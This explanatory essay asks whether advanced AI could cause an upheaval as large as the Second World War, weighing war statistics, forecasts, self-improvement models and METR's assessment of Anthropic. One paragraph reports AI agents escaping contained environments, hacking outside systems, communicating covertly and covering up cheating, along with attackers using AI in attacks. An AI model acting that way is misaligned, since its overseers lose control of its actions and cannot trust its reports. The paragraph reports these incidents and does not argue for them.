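# Could advanced AI cause an upheaval as large as the Second World War?

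## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an upheaval as large as the Second World War, or larger. That war killed tens of millions of people between 1939 and 1945 and remade borders, economies and governments across much of the world. AI is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work that normally takes human thought, such as writing, programming, planning and scientific reasoning. These systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and some historians, economists and AI researchers now expect them to change society as much as almost anything in modern history. They compare the possible change to events such as the Industrial Revolution, the bombing of Hiroshima and a world war.

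AI counts as a cause here if the upheaval would not have grown so large without it. This includes machines acting by themselves, but people could also bring about the upheaval: states could fight over AI, attackers could use it as a weapon, and employers could buy it in place of staff.

### Destruction and transformation

The claim has two senses, because the war caused two kinds of upheaval. Destructive upheaval means deaths, displaced people, lost output and collapsed states. Transformative upheaval means a reordering of work, wealth, power and institutions, for good or ill. Although the war caused both together, AI could cause either one alone.

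The claim could mean that AI would cause as much destruction as the Second World War, or that it would transform society as much. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, and treating it as if it were causes a good deal of confusion in the public argument. For example, a small group might use AI to help design a pathogen, causing an epidemic that kills fifty million people before a vaccine stops it. That would be destruction on the war's scale, but ten years later the survivors might well be doing much the same jobs under the same governments, with wealth in much the same hands. Alternatively, companies might hand most paid work to AI systems over ten years without anyone dying as a result. Output would rise, but wages, which support most households and provide much of most governments' tax revenue, would shrink to a small part of the economy. The owners of the AI systems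 would gain a kind of bargaining power that no employer has had before. Those changes would be comparable to the transformation the war caused.

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including research. Such systems would be more capable than those in general use in 2026. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This defines the technology by its effects, without specifying how capable the systems must be or whether anyone is better off afterwards.

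The definition is also rather loose. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared it with three rival definitions and found all four ambiguous, because nobody had spelled out what a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would consist of. They proposed starting from irreversibility, so that a change counts as transformative if no group could undo it in practice, however motivated, knowledgeable and well resourced. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons also qualify because they permanently changed how great powers judge the risks of fighting one another. Irreversible changes then differ in breadth, or how many areas of life they affect, and in extremity, or how large they are for their time.

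From these properties Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone built three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI, in their narrower use of the phrase, reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the whole economy would be one sign of it.
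- Radically transformative AI is extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that people had thought permanent. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only precedents they offer.

Karnofsky's definition belongs at the top level, despite the shared name. The scheme ranks technologies, not wars, but applying its test to the events of 1939–45 is still instructive. The deaths and the invention of the atomic bomb were irreversible, but people could rebuild cities and factories. Vast destruction can therefore leave fewer permanent changes than its scale suggests, and a permanent change may involve no destruction.

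Not every version of the claim depends on advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI that existed when they wrote could be narrowly transformative, through mass surveillance or autonomous weapons such as drone swarms. They conceded that the effects might not stay narrow, since surveillance could entrench authoritarian rule and autonomous weapons could lead to an unprecedented great-power conflict. They also considered it an open and neglected question whether radical transformation could arrive without a milder stage first to give warning.

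### Short of extinction

Much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was about a different question, the chance that AI kills everyone. Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)* how the term, short for "probability of doom", became mainstream after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

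An upheaval as large as the Second World War is a much lower bar than extinction. An event that killed as many people as the war did would leave billions alive, and it could happen in more ways. Extinction requires that nobody survives anywhere, including on remote islands and in bunkers, which rules out most recorded disasters. A long war between great powers would probably not cause extinction, but it could still match 1939–45 in every respect. Survivors can also rebuild, hold someone responsible and change the rules.

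The claim covers any upheaval "as large as the war, or larger", up to and including extinction. Its probability therefore can't be lower than the probability of extinction from AI, and may be much higher. Refuting the case for extinction also leaves the rest of the range unaddressed. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, a sceptical commentary from September 2026, is an example. It divides the dangers into crises that might cause panic and even loss of life, which it takes seriously, and the end of civilisation, which it does not. A world war fits neither class well, because it is far worse than what most people mean by a crisis, yet civilisation survived the last one.

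Harford reports on a forecasting project that uses finer gradations, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Its questions range from AI disasters that kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds to one that kills a tenth of the world's population. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who takes part in the project, has long held that a forecast is worth little unless it names an objective measure and a deadline. Smaller disasters suit that method better than extinction does, because people would survive to check the forecasts, and the frequency of smaller disasters might inform forecasts of larger ones.

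The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, is less confident about what survivors would do with their chance. He says he has no idea how likely extinction is, but he is more than 90 per cent sure of "some disaster". He counts a very wide range of events as disasters, including a single serious attack on infrastructure, so this is a weaker claim than it sounds. His comparison with Hiroshima concerns the aftermath. Researchers at the think tank Chatham House had argued that only a major crisis would bring governments to coordinate their control of AI, but Garton Ash fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not be enough.

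### Who has made the comparison

Three other statements come up often in this debate, and each compares AI with something different.

The historian Niall Ferguson comes nearest to the claim in its destructive sense. In the subtitle of *AIpocalypse Now*, a column of 23 September, Ferguson (2026) writes that AI will enable the next 9/11, the next global financial crisis and the next pandemic, and, more cautiously, that it "might even be the next world war". A month earlier, in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) suggested a way such a war might start. In one of the futures he listed, a leading AI model runs amok. In the best case it empties the accounts of a medium-sized bank, and in the worst it escalates the cyberwar between the superpowers into a third world war.

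In these passages, Ferguson treats war as a possible result of AI, not as a measure of how large AI's effects would be. This leaves the size of the war open, since a war between superpowers might stop after a week or be far larger than the Second World War. He advises readers not to rely too heavily on alarmed employees of AI companies, and remarks that talk of doom used to help Anthropic raise money. He gives more weight to what AI models have recently proved able to do, and cites Anthropic's disclosure in June 2026 that attackers were using AI in the later and harder stages of their operations. This is fairly good evidence for a worry about cyberattacks, but the claim that they could lead to a world war also needs an argument about how governments would respond.

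The second statement comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story of the near future in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues write that predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 is like predicting how a third world war would go that year, except that past cases offer even less guidance. They are comparing how hard the two are to forecast, not how large their effects would be. On size, they expect the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

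The story still comes close to war. Chinese leaders, short of computer chips, discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan. Chinese spies later steal one of OpenBrain's models, the American president orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries move forces around the island. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and they wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. They say that their uncertainty grows a great deal after 2026, and that 2027 was their single most likely year for such AI at the time of writing, with median estimates somewhat later. A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is coherent, but it doesn't show how probable the chain is, and each added event makes the whole chain less likely.

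The third statement compares AI's effects with the Industrial Revolution and does not mention war. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published the four-sentence text in July 2026. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could then transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The only specific risk they name is large-scale job displacement, and they also mention the prospect of major gains in living standards. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the organisers' release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000 two days later. Ferguson was among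 the signatories, so he has endorsed comparisons with both war and the Industrial Revolution.

This is the transformative sense of the claim, in which the change would resemble the war in its speed. Britain took about a century to industrialise, from the mid-1700s to the mid-1800s. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic when he signed, argued in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them a few years. A change that large within one decade would, like the war, affect people in the middle of their careers and leave institutions no time to adjust.

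The signatures show that a large number of serious economists regard such a change as possible. They don't show how likely the economists think it is, because every sentence about the effects in the text they signed contains a "may" or a "could". Axios attributed the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text short and vague. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution granted that AI might have big effects but objected to the proposed remedy. He ridiculed the idea that policymakers should steer a technology before they understand it, and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine.

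The war appears in these statements both as a possible event and as an example of something hard to predict. Testing the claim as first stated requires setting out the war's effects in figures, then asking how AI could have effects as large.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The leading AI systems in the autumn of 2026 can write working software, answer specialist questions in most sciences, and act as "agents", carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. Garton Ash notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all broken out of the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked into outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article that otherwise casts doubt on talk of AI catastrophe, reports that the agents violated instructions,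 communicated covertly through message boards and covered up cheating. According to a GZERO Media commentary, Anthropic has disclosed that Iran used the company's AI in attacks on American ships, and that military researchers tried to use it to create biological weapons. The same commentary holds that no AI system is yet better than most people at most tasks, although OpenAI has claimed to have reached artificial general intelligence, a term for human-level ability across the board that has no fully agreed criteria. Companies already use AI to speed up AI research. They have not reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, but experts in Silicon Valley told Garton Ash that they expected it within a couple of years.

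### The routes

A single probability of doom gives a reader nothing to check. The two authors in the Breakthrough Journal ask instead for the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind each, and they expect the new risks to look more like old ones than either side admits. It is a reasonable demand to make of the comparison with the war as well. Four routes could lead to an upheaval of that size, and one may set off another:

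- economic disruption, through mass loss of jobs or a financial crash;
- war between states, whether they fight over AI or stumble into war because of it;
- mass killing, by people whom AI helps or by AI systems that nobody can stop;
- the seizure of political power by a few people with control of AI, or its gradual loss by everyone else.

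## How large an upheaval was the Second World War?

To compare those routes with the war, we need a list of measures and the value the war reached on each. Some of the values, such as duration, are firm, and others are little better than guesses. The war lasted six years, from Germany's invasion of Poland on 1 September 1939 to Japan's signing of its surrender on 2 September 1945. But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and *Economics of the World Wars* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2008) counts the Pacific war from then, which makes eight years.

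### Deaths and displacement

Nobody knows to within ten million how many people the war killed. Broadberry and Harrison give 55 million premature deaths. The totals in common use are higher, usually 70 to 85 million, because they add 19 to 28 million deaths from war-related famine and disease to 50 to 56 million people killed directly. Some accounts give 60 to 75 million. Totals that include famine and disease are better for a comparison with AI, because a disaster caused by AI would also kill through hunger and disease, and people would count those deaths.

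Six countries account for nearly all of the 55 million deaths. Broadberry and Harrison put the Soviet Union's dead at 25 million (the Russian government's figure is 26.6 million), China's at 10 million, Germany's at 6.5 million, Poland's at 5 million, Japan's at 2.4 million and Yugoslavia's at 1.7 million. Poland lost about one person in seven, and the Soviet Union one in seven or eight. China lost about one in forty by these figures, though some estimates of its dead are twice as high. The United States lost about 400,000 people, or fewer than one in 300.

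The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1940, so 70 to 85 million deaths were 3.0 to 3.7 per cent of humanity. The same shares of today's population of about 8.3 billion would be roughly 250 to 305 million people. The narrower count of 55 million deaths would equal about 200 million today.

The claim about AI therefore has two possible thresholds for deaths, one more than three times the other. The absolute count better measures how much is lost, since a death matters as much in a world of eight billion people as in a world of two billion, while the proportional count better measures how severely the deaths affect the survivors, who have to keep farms, hospitals and governments running. A disaster that killed 80 million people today would equal the war in absolute deaths but kill just under 1 per cent of humanity. Both standards are reasonable, so anyone who says that AI could kill as many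 people as the war did should say which one they mean. The effect also depends on where the deaths occur. Eighty million deaths spread evenly across the world would leave every state functioning, but the same number in a country of 200 million might well cause its state to collapse.

Figures for displaced people are much less reliable, because nobody counted most of them and many fled more than once. Common estimates are 40 to 60 million for Europe and up to 100 million for China. A cautious estimate is at least 100 million worldwide, or more than 4 per cent of humanity, which would be over 360 million people today. In the mid-2020s, around 120 million people were refugees or otherwise displaced, about as many as the cautious wartime figure but only about 1.5 per cent of the world's population. Few people would call that an upheaval on the scale of the war, so the share of people displaced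 is a better guide than the total number.

### How much of the economy went into the war

Governments kept better records of their spending. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compiles comparable figures for the great powers, including those below. The last column, calculated from Harrison's data, compares average income (GDP, or total output, per person) in 1950 with that in 1938.

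| Country | Military share of national income at the start | Highest recorded share | Physical assets destroyed | Average income in 1950 against 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 17% (1940) | 61% (1942) | 25% of national wealth | up 32% |
| Germany | 23% (1939) | 70% (1943) | 17% of industrial assets | down 16% |
| Japan | 22% (1939) | 76% (1944) | 25% of national wealth | down 21% |
| Britain | 15% (1939) | 55% (1943) | 5% of national wealth | up 14% |
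| Italy | 8% (1939) | 23% (1941) | 10% of industrial assets | up 6% |
| United States | 1% (1939) | 42–45% (1944) | about zero | up 56% |

The shares are not perfectly comparable. The Soviet figures use fixed prewar prices because weapons became cheaper and food more expensive during the war. At the prices of the day, the Soviet share looks much smaller. Japan's figures are available only at the prices of the day. Harrison thinks Germany's share probably reached three quarters in 1944, just before its economy collapsed.

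These changes were fast as well as large. The Soviet Union moved 44 per cent of its national product from civilian to military use in two years, Britain 38 per cent and the United States 31 or 32 per cent. By 1944 the five great powers still fighting had more than 43 million people in uniform, probably over a third of their prewar male population of working age. The shift in output is the most useful measure for the transformative sense of the claim, because it shows how quickly a modern economy has changed what it produces. If AI redirected two fifths of a large country's output within five years, it would match the American war effort on this measure.

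In *The Economics of the Second World War*, Broadberry and Harrison describe the war as the last time Western societies committed themselves to total war, and it may remain the last. In an earlier article, they argue that total war was possible only for a short period. Before 1914, most people were too poor for governments to tax them heavily enough, and too many had to work on the land. After 1945, nuclear weapons gave states enormous destructive power for a few billion dollars. A future war could therefore kill as many people as the Second World War while using a small fraction of national output, so a war with low mobilisation could still be a large one.

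### Damage and recovery

World output is a poor measure of the war's effects. Harrison's estimates of the great powers' output add up to about a third more in 1944 than in 1938, mainly because American output nearly doubled. GDP includes tanks as well as tractors, so it rose while many households had much less to live on.

The damage is much clearer in individual countries. French output halved between 1939 and 1945, and Soviet output fell by a third between 1940 and 1942. German output per person fell by 74 per cent from its wartime peak to 1946. Consumer spending per person fell by 64 per cent in both Japan and Greece and by 58 per cent in France. In one large dataset, consumer spending per person fell by a tenth or more in 23 countries, and the average fall among them was 34 per cent.

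Economies recovered surprisingly quickly. Germany and Japan were still poorer in 1950 than in 1938, but they passed their prewar incomes within about a decade of surrendering. By 1956, according to Harrison, German income per person was roughly 30 per cent above its prewar trend. Factories had often survived better than houses, and in western Germany firms had added industrial capacity faster than bombing destroyed it. Broadberry and Harrison found that the countries whose incomes fell furthest in the war generally grew fastest afterwards.

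Other research finds that the usual outcome is much worse. *Recovery from economic disasters*, which examines 180 disasters in 38 countries over two centuries, finds an average loss of output of more than 20 per cent for as long as twenty years, with full recovery only after more than fifty. Barro, Steinsson and Ursúa, in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimate that countries later regain only about half of the consumption they lose. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, studied 135 conflicts over the past 75 years and found that GDP fell by 12 per cent on average and had not recovered after a decade. The fall was deeper in civil wars than in wars between states.

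Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline, since an economy can pass its prewar level and still be well below its prewar trend. That can't explain West Germany, though, which passed both. Broadberry and Harrison give some of the credit for the recovery to the Allies, who designed a better international economy after 1945 than after 1918, when poorer countries did not catch up as they did after 1945. The speed of the postwar recovery was therefore partly a political achievement, and the survivors of an AI disaster could not assume they would recover as quickly.

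### States and institutions

By 1942 Germany, Italy and Japan had taken control of territories where nearly 350 million people, about 15 per cent of humanity, had lived before the war. Germany and its allies had conquered about a dozen European states. By the end of the war, all three aggressors had lost the regimes that took them into it, and Germany had lost its sovereignty altogether.

The victors then set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and in 1947 the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which later became the World Trade Organization. Several of these institutions still manage much of the world's affairs. Harrison traces the economic institutions to an American belief that the break-up of world trade between the wars had helped cause the Second World War. Changes within countries were nearly as large. Britain introduced universal health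 care, secondary education for all and social insurance after 1945. In much of Western Europe, workers held back wage demands, firms invested heavily in return, and governments promised to keep demand steady.

### What the war caused and what it hastened

Counting everything that changed between 1939 and 1950 as a result of the Second World War overstates the war's effects. The statistician Arthur Bowley faced the same difficulty in 1930, when he wrote about the First World War. He sorted changes into those mainly unconnected with the war, those it sped up or slowed down, and those that apparently arose from it. Broadberry and Harrison report that he was reluctant to put anything in the third group except the deaths, the destruction of capital, and the new economic relations between Europe and the United States. Including those new relations now looks doubtful, because the American economy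 had begun to overtake Europe's well before 1914.

Women's employment in the United States is a good test, because many people credit the war with changing it. According to *Women, War and Wages*, 28 per cent of American women over 15 were in the labour force in 1940 and more than 34 per cent in 1945, while 16 million men served in the forces. In *The Role of World War II in the Rise of Women's Employment* (1991), the economic historian Claudia Goldin used surveys from 1944 and 1951 that asked women about their past work to check how much of this increase lasted. She found that half of the married women employed in 1950 had already been working in 1940. More than half of the decade's new entrants joined after the war, and most of those who joined during it left before 1950. She concluded that the war's direct influence was "more modest" than commonly believed, although it had significant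 indirect effects.

*Shocking Labor Supply* (Goldin and Olivetti, 2013) later found a lasting effect that the surveys had missed. It compared white married women in 1950 and 1960 with similar women in 1940, across American states that had sent different shares of their men to war, from 40 per cent of those aged 18 to 44 up to nearly 54 per cent. Among women with at least a high-school education who had been married with children during the war, those from a typical high-mobilisation state worked about 2.9 weeks more in 1960 than those from a typical low-mobilisation state, an increase of around a quarter. The study found no reliable effect among less educated women. One likely reason is that the two groups did different work during the war. Nearly 80 per cent of the high-school graduates in wartime jobs had white-collar positions, against 25 per cent of the others.

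This is good evidence that the war permanently changed some women's working lives. But a comparison between states can't detect a change that happened equally in all of them, such as a general shift in opinion about working wives. In Bowley's scheme, the rise in women's employment is probably one of the changes that the war hastened.

It is harder to say how much the war contributed to decolonisation. In 1938 nearly 600 million people, about a quarter of humanity, lived in British, French and Dutch colonies. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 99 in 1960, and most of the new members were former colonies or other territories that had gained independence. The case that the war was a cause is strong in Asia. Japan drove the British out of Malaya and Burma and the Dutch out of the East Indies, which destroyed the idea that European rule was permanent, and Indonesian leaders declared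 independence two days after Japan announced its surrender. Britain also came out of the war deep in debt, much of it to India.

But independence movements were already strong before 1939. Britain had given Indian provinces a large measure of self-government in 1935. The United States had passed a law in 1934 promising the Philippines independence after a ten-year transition, and it kept to that timetable in 1946 despite the war. Most African colonies did not become independent until about 1960 or later. Portugal, which had stayed neutral, kept its African empire until a revolution at home in 1974. The war probably determined the timing and manner of independence for many Asian colonies, but the empires would probably have ended without it. Hastening independence can still be a very large effect. If the war brought Indian independence forward by ten years, it changed who governed nearly 400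 million people for a decade.

### Other disasters on the same measures

The First World War killed 15 to 22 million people, or roughly 1 per cent of humanity, far fewer than the Second. The two wars were much closer in their political effects, as the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires all fell in the First. In the 20 cases where consumer spending dropped by a tenth or more, it fell by 24 per cent on average.

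By contrast, the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed many people but had little effect on states and institutions. A common estimate is about 40 million deaths, though others run from under 20 million to 100 million. Forty million was 2.1 per cent of the world's population, a share equal to about 175 million people today. By deaths, the pandemic was more than half the size of the Second World War. Yet it reduced GDP by only about 6 per cent in a typical country, and no empire fell because of it.

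The Great Depression killed few people directly, but *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, lists it with the world wars among the main economic disasters since 1870. Output per person in the United States fell by 29 per cent. The Depression also broke world trade into rival blocs, which Broadberry and Harrison count among the causes of the war that followed. An economic upheaval with much smaller immediate effects than the war can therefore help cause such a war.

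COVID-19 was a smaller upheaval than the war on every measure. Estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, run from about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 to more than 25 million over a longer period. That is 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of humanity, less than a tenth of the share killed in the war. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and was above its 2019 level a year later.

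### The yardstick

The table sets out the war's value on each measure and whether a change without mass violence or economic collapse could match it.

| Measure | Value in the Second World War | How certain | Within reach of a peaceful transformation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, absolute | 70–85 million; 55 million on a narrower count | Fair | No |
| Deaths, proportional | 3.0–3.7% of humanity; 250–305 million people today | Fair | No |
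| People displaced by force | At least 100 million; over 4% of humanity | Weak | No |
| Economy redirected | 42–76% of national income at the peak in five of six great powers; up to 44% moved in two years | Good | Yes |
| Living standards lost | Average fall of 34% in consumer spending in 23 hard-hit countries | Fair | No, but a depression could come close |
| Time to recovery | About a decade for Germany and Japan | Good for these countries; other disasters often take longer | Does not arise |
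| States conquered or overthrown | About a dozen European states conquered; regimes fell in Germany, Italy and Japan | Good | Overthrow yes, conquest no |
| States founded | United Nations membership rose from 51 to 99 by 1960 | Good count, disputed cause | Yes |
| Institutions created | United Nations, IMF, World Bank, world trade rules, wider welfare states | Good count, partly disputed cause | Yes |
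| Duration | Six years, or eight from 1937 | Good | Yes |

States have fallen peacefully before. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries in 1991 with far less bloodshed than the wars that ended earlier empires. A peaceful transformation could also redirect as much of an economy as the war did and force governments to build institutions as important as those the war produced. To be comparable, it would have to do several of these things in many large countries at once and within about a decade, since almost any society changes that much over a century.

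Only a catastrophe could cause deaths, flight and conquest on the scale of the Second World War. To match the war as a destructive upheaval, AI would have to cause at least 70 million deaths by the lower threshold, or 250 million by the higher one.

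## How fast could AI speed up its own development and the rest of science?

To match the war, AI would have to change the world a great deal within about a decade, and few technologies have spread that fast. The main reason to expect AI to be different is that it can do some of the research that improves it. If it speeds up that research, more capable systems will arrive sooner, and they might then speed up other sciences.

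### The feedback loop

Researchers at an AI company think of ways to improve the next model, write code to try them, run experiments and decide what to try next. AI systems already do part of this work. When they do it well, the company finds improvements sooner and builds a better model, which can do more of the work on its successor. This loop can speed up progress long before it reaches recursive self-improvement, in which people would do little or none of the work.

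The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that progress could instead slow down, even if machines did all the research, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

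Software efficiency is the amount of capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months on average.

Suppose software efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. But if AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the research they can do in a month on the same computers. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

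When r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the AI systems work twice as fast, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long. When r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
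| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| All five | Under 3 years | 5 years | Nearly 10 years |

With r at 2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into 41 months. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. In any real system some limit would prevent that, but software might improve enormously first. With r at 0.7, progress slows unless the company keeps adding computers or staff.

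Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally. Making software 1 per cent more efficient changes how hard the next improvement is to find and makes the AI systems looking for it more capable. If together these effects raise the pace of improvement by more than 1 per cent, progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In the simple model, the combined effect is 2 − 1/r per cent, which is 1.5 when r is 2 and 0.57 when r is 0.7.

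So a great deal depends on whether r is above or below 1, and past data do not show which it is. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, keeping progress steady has required ever more research. But the simple model gives this result for any r, whether 0.7 or 2, because a fixed number of human researchers would always take longer over each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates for software, including those of Eth and Davidson (2025), which imply that software progress would not accelerate without other feedback loops. However, past software progress also depended on companies buying more and more chips, so it is hard to tell how much the research would have achieved without them.

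### Chips, experiments and judgement

In the simple model, AI systems that are twice as efficient do twice as much useful research. This probably overstates the gain, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. More efficient software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but researchers may have to test some ideas on the largest models to find out whether they work.

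Even a fairly mild shortage of chips could make software progress slow gradually instead of accelerating. Suppose r is 2, but experiments have to wait for chips, so doubling software efficiency raises useful research by only 32 per cent. Each doubling still needs 41 per cent more research than the last, so it takes about 7 per cent longer.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several other possible shortages. AI systems may lack "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying, so human researchers would still limit the pace of progress. A company may not have enough chips to run its AI researchers or to train a larger model. High-quality data could run out, although other researchers argue that most software progress lets developers get more out of existing data. However, better AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips.

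Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. Because the gains compound, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, and about four times as productive at 15 per cent.

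The loop does not yet sustain itself on this estimate. Cunningham and colleagues add that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also stress how uncertain the data and the model are. The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which is difficult to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. Its experiments could understate the speed-up by missing the developers and tasks that gained most from AI.

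### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later examined one company much more closely, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took up the time of two or three full-time employees. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models.

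METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR staff disagreed on some points and that the gain might not extend to messier work.

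The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The data included models that the public had never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026.

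The result depended on METR's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. "Twice as fast" is therefore best read as a rough figure for one company, and it may well be too high for the industry.

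#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. AI research acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up AI development, would then be about 1.7. Applying the same share to the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give about 1.3.

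METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not cause the speed-up. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. New training methods are an obvious candidate. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. They first appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes some of their effect, but they illustrate how progress can speed up without AI doing the research.

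Another METR measure, the time horizon, shows that AI was already improving faster before October 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds to problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks to put them all on one scale. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a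 sizeable share of spending on computing power.

Longer horizons matter for the feedback loop because much of research consists of long tasks, but they don't guarantee reliable work. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025 that newer ones have overtaken, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

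Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them far more than one would expect from the benchmark results. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, with a previous model, they had claimed half that gain. If human work were the only input to AI research, a twelvefold gain should have sped up progress by much more than a factor of two. Either the employees overestimate the gain, or something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, now limits the pace.

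Anthropic's code output raises the same difficulty. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that, if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, research output need not have grown eightfold, because coding is only part of the researchers' work.

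#### Could the pace keep rising?

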